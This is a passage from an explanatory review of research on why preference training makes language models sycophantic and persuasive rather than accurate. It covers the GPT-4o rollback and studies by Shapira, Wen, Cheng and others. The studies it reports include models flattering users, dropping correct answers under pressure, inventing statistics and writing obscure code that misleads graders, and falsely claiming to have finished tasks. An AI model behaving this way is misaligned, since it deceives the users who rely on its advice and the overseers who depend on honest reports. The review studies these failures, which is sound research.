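The model also has to stay confident once the user has given an opinion. It might give the correct explanation 99% of the time when a user asks a neutral question, but only 70% of the time when the user suggests the wrong one. The starting rate of wrong explanations for the second user is then 30% rather than 1%. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested had this weakness and abandoned correct answers when challenged, even though GPT-4 reported an average confidence of about 99% in its first answers. The pattern looked much the same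 for answers in which the assistants had claimed at least 95% confidence.

### Why winning most comparisons is not enough

It might seem that graders who choose endorsing answers in most comparisons must produce a positive reward gap. Shapira and colleagues show that this is false. What matters is a quantity they call the mixed-pair bias statistic. A mixed pair consists of one endorsing and one correcting answer to the same prompt, and the statistic averages the log-odds of graders' choices over all such pairs:

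B = average of ln[P(endorsing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred)]

When the Bradley–Terry formula describes the graders accurately, B equals the reward gap. But an average of log-odds can differ in sign from what a count of wins would suggest, because lopsided comparisons carry much more weight than close ones.

For example, suppose nine out of ten endorsing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so rude that it wins only once in 1,000 comparisons. Graders then choose the endorsing answer 54% of the time overall. The log-odds are about 0.41 for the ordinary endorsements and −6.91 for the rude ones, so B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 6.91, or about −0.33. Weak optimization would reduce endorsement, mainly by getting rid of the rude answers.

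Stronger optimization would then increase total endorsement. Once the rude answers have almost disappeared, the ordinary endorsements continue to become more common relative to the corrections, and in this example total endorsement rises above its starting level when β passes about 0.2. A developer who checked only the effect of a little training would draw the wrong conclusion about the effect of more.

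Training can also reduce endorsement even when endorsing answers have the higher average score. Suppose every endorsing answer scores 1, nine-tenths of corrections score 0, and the remaining tenth, which are unusually clear and tactful, score 3. Starting from 30%, endorsement rises to 34% at β = 0.5 but falls to 7% by β = 2, because the few excellent corrections now have most of the weight. So if an advisor occasionally corrects users in a way graders rate very highly, training can make those corrections more common.

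The examples so far assume that one score per answer can reproduce the graders' choices, but real preferences may not fit any set of scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which graders usually prefer an endorsing answer to one correction, that correction to a second one, and the second correction to the endorsing answer. In their example, B is about 0.32, but the best-fitting scores give a reward gap of about −0.07.

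They prove that B still determines the direction if it is large compared with the reward model's errors. If those errors average ε on mixed pairs, and every probability involved lies between δ and 1 − δ, the reward gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). This condition is demanding, since for the 55% graders, with δ = 0.1, the reward model would have to predict graders' choice probabilities to within about 1.8 percentage points on average.

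B can be positive because graders like supportive answers or because they share the user's misconception. The theory does not distinguish between these causes, because both produce the same choices and therefore the same scores. If shared misconceptions play a large part, Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest when users grade answers to their own questions. The theory also suggests correcting the bias by subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, which would require a reliable way to detect when the user is wrong.

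### Measuring the reward gap

The algebra does not show how often real reward models favor endorsement. Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used questions that Sharma and colleagues had released, in which the user suggests an answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user's stance and 64 that were accurate.

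The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones did no better. It was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer.

On the other 60–70% of prompts, corrections scored higher, so optimization should have made the advisor more truthful. Best-of-N selection on a different model's answers confirmed this pattern. As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive measured gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one. This helps explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results. Any large set of questions probably contains both kinds, and the overall trend depends on how many there are of each, how large the gaps are, and how evenly the model's initial answers were split between agreement and correction.

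The experiment is less independent of the theory than it may appear. The same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so a match in direction was to be expected. The test does establish that a gap measured on answers written on instruction carries over to answers that another model gives without such instructions. Shapira and colleagues also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found that it had become more sycophantic. That agrees with the theory, but a single pair of models is not enough to tell which part of the training was responsible.

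The 30–40% should also be treated as a rough estimate. A model told to support the user may write more warmly or with fewer qualifications, and the reward models may have been scoring that style. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or emotional tone. Some prompts also contain no false belief, so endorsing the user's suggestion is not an error. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue, and one template has the user suggest the correct answer.

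Most importantly for grader bias, the experiment starts with finished reward models, so it doesn't measure B from human choices and then check whether the reward model learns the corresponding gap. The theorems support that link, but they assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them as well as the formula allows, and training that reaches the exact optimum. They also treat each prompt separately, whereas a real model that learns to contradict users about astronomy may start to contradict them about medicine too. The best-of-N formula is more reliable because, given the scores, it describes the selection exactly.

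### Sycophancy from before the graders

Optimization can amplify a habit only if the model already has it, so how much graders matter depends partly on how sycophantic the model already is when they start grading it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy is in place before preference training begins.

Yang and colleagues studied three small models whose developers have published a copy from each stage of training. These models first learn to predict text, then learn to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then go through preference training. The researchers measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, sided with the user's stated opinion, or flattered users and spared their feelings when giving personal advice. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses just before and just after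 preference training.

| Type of sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flattering or sparing the user | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. The average change across all nine was about a quarter of a point. Two of the three models abandoned correct answers less often after this training, and that measure is the closest to the theory of Shapira and colleagues. The largest late increase came from a final round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which used no graders. After that round, OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions 11.7 points more often.

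This is strong evidence against the common assumption that preference training made these models sycophantic. It doesn't refute the amplification theorem, which allows changes in either direction and predicts little change if the pressure is weak or if positive and negative gaps cancel out. Yang and colleagues also found signs of the bias that the theorem requires. They identified a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes sycophantic answers from others. In all three families, the answers that won comparisons in the training data activated this direction more than those that lost. The measure is more convincing for two of the models than for OLMo 3, where artificially strengthening the direction hardly changed how sycophantic the answers were.

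The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning activated the direction about as strongly as the preference data did, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. On this account, graders do favor agreement, but the models had already learned the same habit from the much larger set of fine-tuning examples.

Other studies place the origin of sycophancy elsewhere. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that some of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure it. A model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion outweighs the answer's initial lead. If a suggestion shifts the log-odds by 2.5 towards a wrong option in two models, the model whose correct answer led by 2 will switch, but the one whose correct answer led by 4 will not. The second model looks more independent, even though the user influenced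 both equally.

Yao and colleagues therefore measured the lead and the influence separately, in 13 versions of openly available models. Every model that had only learned to predict text already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave a professor's claims more weight than an unreliable source's. These models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected. Every version with further training yielded more often, including those that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not yet preference training.

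In their measurements, when the user's objection named an alternative, most of the further-trained models gave up confident answers nearly as often as less confident ones. Confidence when asked the question alone therefore gave these models little protection, and the theorem's protection applies only if the model is still confident after the user has spoken.

Graders may still have influenced the earlier stages indirectly. Yang and colleagues note that larger commercial models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote many of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. A small model that imitates them could pick up the preferences of graders who never saw its answers. Yang and colleagues can't test this because the commercial developers don't publish their training data. Their three models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so graders could have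 a larger effect on the advisors most people use.

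## Users as graders in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also use their users as graders. ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in April 2025 OpenAI made those ratings part of the reward for an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) that ChatGPT had begun to praise virtually any idea a user proposed. OpenAI published a short statement on April 29 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. In the longer one, OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

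### What changed in training

OpenAI combines several reward signals when it trains ChatGPT's models and chooses how much weight to give each one. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The April update included new ways of using feedback, fresher data, and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. It added the thumbs ratings as another reward signal.

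Each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they could still make the model more sycophantic. Suppose, for example, that when a user is wrong, a correction earns on average 0.30 points more total reward than an answer that agrees, and that three changes each shift the balance by 0.12 points towards agreement. Any one of them alone leaves corrections ahead by 0.18 points, but all three together put agreement ahead by 0.06.

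OpenAI believes that the changes in the April 2025 update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

OpenAI certainly added the thumbs ratings, and the updated model was certainly more sycophantic. OpenAI called the causal link between the two an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it was more direct, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither statement gives the weight of the thumbs ratings or describes a version of the model trained without them, which would show how much they mattered. OpenAI was more cautious about memory, which it had seen make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

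### How the update passed review

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as math, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of its launch process.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Expert testers who spent time talking to it were less comfortable, and some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

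OpenAI had to choose between the users' approval and the testers' vague doubts. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on training from user ratings because it also relied on users' judgment. If users give higher ratings to a model that agrees with them, training on those ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the change then appears as an improvement in the A/B test. Only the expert testers raised concerns that were broadly right, but they had no numerical measure to compare with the users' ratings.

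The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Users helped expose a problem that the A/B test had missed. Perhaps the much larger audience included more people who disliked the flattery, or perhaps users found it harder to ignore once others had pointed it out.

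OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and might let volunteers try some models early. Most of its promises concern reviewing models before release. The main promise about the reward was to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, and OpenAI did not commit in either statement to removing thumbs ratings from training.

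### When the person asking is also the grader

A hired grader usually judges answers to someone else's question, under written instructions and often with two answers to compare. A ChatGPT user rates the answer to their own question, may hold the belief at issue, and judges how satisfying the answer is at that moment. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer usually hasn't seen the correction the model could have given instead.

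Users also know things that hired graders don't, such as whether a set of instructions fixed their printer. OpenAI says the thumbs signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The signal causes problems when the user is mistaken about a question and has no quick way to find out.

Shapira and colleagues call labeling "author-coupled" when the person who supplies the prompt also judges the answers. They conjecture that training on such labels produces more sycophantic reward models and advisors than training on the choices of independent graders. They reason that people favor answers that match their own beliefs, and a person who asks a question based on a mistaken belief is certain to hold that belief.

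Suppose 20% of people believe that the Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons. When they compare an answer that endorses this belief with a correction, believers choose the endorsement 80% of the time and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If a believer asks the question and a random sample of people grades the answers, the endorsement wins

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%

of comparisons. If believers grade the answers to their own questions, it wins 80%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, with independent graders and ln(0.8/0.2), or +1.39, with the authors. The same population therefore produces a reward for correcting the user in one case and for agreeing in the other.

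The difference would be smaller if graders chose agreeable answers mainly because they sound supportive, since independent graders might choose them nearly as often as the authors do. But authors may care more about support because their own pride is at stake. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said that a developer deliberately trained a chatbot to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to its honest assessments of their personalities, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

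Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and no one else appears to have tested it directly. Researchers could ask authors and independent graders to judge the same pairs of answers, train a reward model on each set of choices and compare the two models.

The closest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta, who audited three preference datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI judge to rate how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The first dataset, Chatbot Arena, contains votes by members of the public on answers from competing models. The second, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, contains the choices of crowd workers who picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. The third, Community Alignment, contains the choices of annotators in five countries and was designed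 to capture diverse values.

The table shows how often graders preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
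| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Across all claims, the real users of Chatbot Arena favored agreement slightly less than the HH-RLHF crowd workers did, but they favored it far more than the crowd workers on invalid moral claims, where the conjecture predicts the largest difference. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

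This pattern gives the conjecture some support, but the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, any of which could explain it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train reward models on the three datasets. They also point out that much of the preference for agreement is appropriate, because many users are right. A reward model could still learn from those cases to favor agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong.

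### Better ratings for worse advice

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether people prefer an advisor that tells them they are right. In March 2026, *Science* published an expanded version with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

The researchers first compared 11 models with human advisors. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to The Decoder's report on the published version. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. One poster had left trash hanging on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home,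 while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned each person to a version instructed to treat the participant's actions as justified or to one instructed to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, and the reduction was 28% in an experiment with hypothetical conflicts. According to The Decoder, when participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had talked to the critical version apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to the agreeable one.

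Participants nevertheless rated the agreeable advisor's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They called it objective or fair about as often as the other group did the critical version. Neither a colder, more machine-like style nor knowing that the advice came from an AI protected them.

A developer who used these ratings as a reward would therefore train the model to give the advice that made people less willing to apologize. The ratings also leave out the other person in the conflict, who doesn't get to rate the advice. The agreeable advisor mentioned that person significantly less often.

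The experiments do not show how strongly people prefer flattery to good advice. The critical version treated participants as wrong whatever they had done, so part of the 9% may be a reasonable dislike of an advisor that condemns everyone. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version for comparison. They also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live conversations, so some participants who declined to apologize may have been right. Reddit users had judged the hypothetical conflicts, but their verdicts reflect the norms of one mostly American community.

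The results are also hard to extend to factual questions. A person who receives bad code or a wrong train time usually finds out quickly and can rate the answer accordingly. In all three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited, graders favored agreement less for contested factual claims than for contested moral ones. This fits Sharma and colleagues' earlier finding that graders favor truthful answers, all else equal. Medical and financial questions may be closer to the moral ones, since the user might not discover a mistake for years.

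### Waiting before asking

OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help if users came to regret advice they had liked, as some do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. In about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached them to write, often to a partner or relative, and many regretted it immediately. They would probably have rated the advice lower the next day.

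In another group of about 50 cases, users had adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that the chatbot endorsed, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of the users still believed what it had told them, so collecting their ratings later would not make the ratings more accurate.

Such cases were rare, with severe distortion of beliefs possible in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. People choose whether to leave a rating, so the data can't show how all users felt, but a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings relies on the same self-selected feedback.

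Some users notice sycophancy and dislike it. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' online discussions, some stop chatting with the chatbot and use it only for practical tasks. A developer who tracks usage over months might see this as a warning. But the thumbs data could become more favorable to sycophancy, because users who stop asking for advice also stop rating it, and those who enjoy the flattery then give a larger share of the ratings.

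Replacing users with an AI judge has its own risks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for desirable qualities. Its instructions for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that validate the user's views, and those for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. The researchers then trained a small model on each of 20 such qualities and on its opposite. Models trained on the qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. This effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they used 20 randomly chosen qualities instead, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

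### What a sycophancy test can miss

A developer can catch the next sycophantic update before launch only if its tests resemble the conversations in which users get flattered. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. When the models had no other information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%.

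The researchers then placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Tests without profiles therefore probably understate sycophancy in assistants that remember their users. However, the profiles were synthetic, and they had less effect when a long conversation separated them from the question. The result gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory. It also makes it less clear that more personalization, which the company promised as a response to sycophancy, would reduce it.

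A test's results also depend on its imaginary users. Without profiles, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, 16.6% from those in between and 14.0% from those who seemed open to it. If a test has equal numbers of each, keeping only the users who seemed open would lower the average from about 21.6% to 14.0%.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses the model's own judgment as the standard for personal questions with no agreed answer. The model first judges an action by an unnamed person, then replies to a user who describes the same action as their own. Sycophancy is measured by how much the model's response shifts, for example from criticizing the stranger to reassuring the user. This avoids relying on Reddit users' verdicts, but a model that has learned to excuse everyone would show no shift and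 appear unbiased.

Most of these tests also use an AI judge to classify the answers, and researchers check the judge against people. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), the judge matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another only 75.2% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report about 92% agreement for their judge. The standard for sycophancy therefore comes from another group of graders, and a bias they share would also affect the test.

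Finally, these tests score one reply at a time. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who asked Claude for ready-to-send romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges in a conversation, and each message might have seemed harmless on its own. OpenAI identified a similar gap in its own training, saying it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

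## Answers that persuade graders without being right

A grader who doesn't want to be flattered or agreed with may still accept a wrong answer because it is well argued. Training could then teach an advisor to argue better without making it right more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this by having people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, on problems whose correct answers the researchers knew.

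### Better arguments for the same answers

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The graders included teachers, writers and students, who could consult the story but had only three minutes to judge whether the chosen answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset, and experienced Python programmers had about ten minutes to test each one. Wen and colleagues dismissed applicants who were careless or who simply agreed with the model during practice, which left 35 graders for the stories and 10 for the programs.

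The training rewards came from automated sources, not from these graders. For the stories, the researchers used two reward models in separate runs, one trained to predict which answers were correct and the other trained on people's preferences in Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs for passing a couple of easy tests. These imperfect rewards stood in for hurried graders, and the human study then checked whether a model that had learned to satisfy them would also fool people.

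With the Chatbot Arena reward, the model's accuracy on the story questions fell from about 52% to about 50%, which is what it would get by guessing. Its accuracy on the programming problems started at around 35% and did not improve. But graders approved more of its work after training. The share of wrong answers they accepted as correct (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points for the stories and 18.3 for the programs.

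Suppose a model is right half the time, and graders accept 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They approve 55% of its answers, and an approved answer has a 64% chance of being right. If training raises the false positive rate by 24 points, to 64%, and changes nothing else, graders approve 67% of the answers, but an approved answer has only a 52% chance of being right. A developer who tracked approval would see a 12-point gain, even though an approved answer would now be only slightly more likely to be right than the model's average answer.

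Between 71% and 90% of graders, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes when they judged the trained model, so the increase did not come from a few gullible graders. Graders also tried at least as hard with the trained model. The story graders used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

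In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only when its answer was correct. Accuracy rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the model misled graders far less often than the versions trained on imperfect rewards. This suggests flaws in the reward caused most of the problem.

### How the wrong answers got through

Both versions of the model invented evidence for their answers, but the trained one was better at it. On a question about free access to research journals, the trained model quoted billion-dollar estimates that Wen and colleagues identify as fabricated. The grader accepted the wrong answer and explained that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Before training, the model sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, which graders noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and their mistakes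 about cause and effect were harder to spot.

The trained model's programs were harder to read. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. The original model's program had a clear structure that let the grader find the faulty part. The trained model's program used confusing nested loops, so the grader gave up on reading it and wrote some tests instead, all of which the program passed. The trained model also wrote fewer lines that would obviously crash on unusual inputs, which graders tended to check first.

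Earlier researchers had built a detector that used internal activity to recognize when a model deliberately trained to sabotage its code had written an incorrect program. It worked almost perfectly on that model, but a similar detector did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats such behavior as a form of indifference to truth. It argues that models become indifferent when training encourages reward hacking, which is getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The results include empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which is misleading someone with statements that are literally true. Paltering is especially hard for a grader to catch because checking each sentence would turn up no factual errors.

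### A story the model could not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) say in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* that ordinary RLHF might not have produced these results. When they reran the experiment, planning to extend it, they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions.

They found a likely reason in the code, which cut off each story after 482 tokens (words or fragments of words). GPT-4o judged that more than 86% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model usually couldn't work out the answer. The reward models were given none of the story, which meant they couldn't check the answer and had little to reward except a convincing argument.

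Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward after giving both models the full story. They also replaced the original Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, asked it to reason before choosing an answer, and told the reward model to distrust quotations that did not appear in the story. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues then reintroduced the missing text problem but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed near the level of guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose, and such a fall was their test for reward hacking. They conclude that the original result is fragile. This is weaker evidence than the first comparison, because a model that is already guessing has little accuracy to lose. The original drop was only about two points. The more important change in Wen and colleagues' study was how many wrong answers people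 accepted, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part.

Errors could also become more persuasive even as accuracy rises. If accuracy rose from 49% to 72% while the share of wrong answers that graders accepted rose from 40% to 64%, accepted errors would fall only from about 20 to 18 per 100 answers.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say that they made the reward flawed on purpose. They argue that people with limited time cannot check a long article either, and that popular training software often truncates text. They also say that they never told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these limits, and that the earlier debate experiments it drew on gave judges other help, such as verified quotations.

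Whether the setup is realistic probably depends on the question. A company training a model to answer questions about documents would normally supply the documents, so this part of the original experiment looks like a poor guide to such training. But people often ask advisors about things that neither the advisor nor a grader can determine, such as the cause of a pain that no doctor has examined. An honest advisor would say it lacked the information to answer. Wen and colleagues' model could not learn to do that because it had to choose A or B.

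The programming result is less exposed to these objections. The experiment truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But the reward came from automatic tests, so the result shows what can happen when checks are weak, rather than how people's preferences affect training.

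The time limit could matter as well. Wen and colleagues did not vary it or compare graders of different ability, so nobody can tell from their data how many mistakes more time would have prevented. Neither group measured how often graders accept wrong answers from current advisors, which are far more capable than the Llama models. Developers have reported current models falsely claiming to have finished tasks, but these reports do not show whether training on approval made the claims more convincing.

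### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Fabricated statistics may persuade people partly because they sound authoritative. To separate tone from content, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed five language models to answer prompts in either an authoritative, assertive and persuasive style or a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" one. They also asked for versions in very simple language and in very complex language.

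Crowdworkers who could not see these instructions marked each answer for several kinds of error. The researchers then checked 300 answers to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
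| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. They marked assertive answers as wrong less than a third as often as cautious ones, while the researchers found errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones. The researchers found errors in assertive answers eleven times as often as the crowdworkers did. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented information in the prompt.

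The researchers' figures are rough because they checked only about 60 answers in each style, so any percentage could easily be off by ten points. They were also testing their own hypothesis. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they had fewer chances to be wrong. Still, the gap between the groups for assertive answers is much too large for the sample size to explain.

Complex language had less effect on the crowdworkers, who marked 4.4% of the complex answers as factually wrong and 5.1% of the simple ones. The researchers found errors in 18.6% of the complex answers and 25.0% of the simple ones, so the complex language did not conceal extra errors in this case.

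Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But they paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which implies that workers typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time, workers also had to look for several other kinds of error, so it is unsurprising that many seem to have relied on how an answer sounded.

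Graders' general impressions also affected their ratings. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly called these answers irrelevant, but were also more likely to call them factually wrong, even though the swap didn't affect their accuracy. Scores may therefore reflect more than accuracy even when graders are asked to rate it separately.

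A separate group gave answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. When graders had to look for specific errors before giving the overall score, their scores reflected those errors more closely. This improvement takes little effort, but it can only help with errors that graders notice.

### Length, formatting and the word "probably"

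Graders also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive. Hosking and colleagues cite an analysis by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to ChatGPT's verbose, chatty style.

Preferring a fuller answer is not always a mistake, since it may explain more. Formatting might sway graders too, but Hosking and colleagues asked only whether answers followed the format the prompt required. Their results do not show whether graders prefer an answer with headings and bullet points to an otherwise identical one without them.

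How graders treat uncertainty probably matters more for an advisor than how they treat length. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the cautious answers got the lowest overall scores of any style. Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in them than in ordinary answers, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious ones.

Suppose an advisor is right about 70% of the time on some kind of medical question. It can write "The cause is X" or "The cause is probably X", and graders who see no error prefer the first version 60% of the time. When X is wrong and they notice, they choose the first version only 10% of the time. If they notice a fraction d of the errors, the confident version wins

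0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × [(1 − d) × 0.6 + d × 0.1] = 0.6 − 0.15d

of all comparisons. Graders would have to catch two-thirds of the errors before "probably" won half the time. If they caught one error in eleven, the confident version would win about 59%, and training would push the advisor towards certainty that it had no basis for. Nobody in this example objects to honest uncertainty on principle. Graders like a clear answer slightly more, and they rarely see the cases in which clarity was a mistake.

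The experiment is an imperfect test of this because Hosking and colleagues told the models to write as if they did not know the topic, which is different from saying "probably" when the evidence is mixed and speaking plainly when it is not. Graders might rate an advisor more favorably if it expressed doubt only when it had reason to, but they would still need some way to tell that its doubts were justified.

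The evidence that RLHF made models more assertive is only preliminary. Across the answers in the study, assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but good answers may sound more assertive anyway. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers received the same quality scores. Cohere's Command 52B, which learned from preference scores by a different method, was less assertive than models with the same scores. The two models differ in many other ways, and both date from 2023, so the comparison can't establish how confident today's advisors are or why. It does show that an answer can score well without sounding especially certain.

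### When the better answer carries a bias

Graders can also encourage an unwanted trait while judging quality correctly. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better answers shared an irrelevant feature. When a prompt contained "can you", the model wrote a good answer that mentioned "AI" about half the time and a worse answer that didn't mention it the other half.

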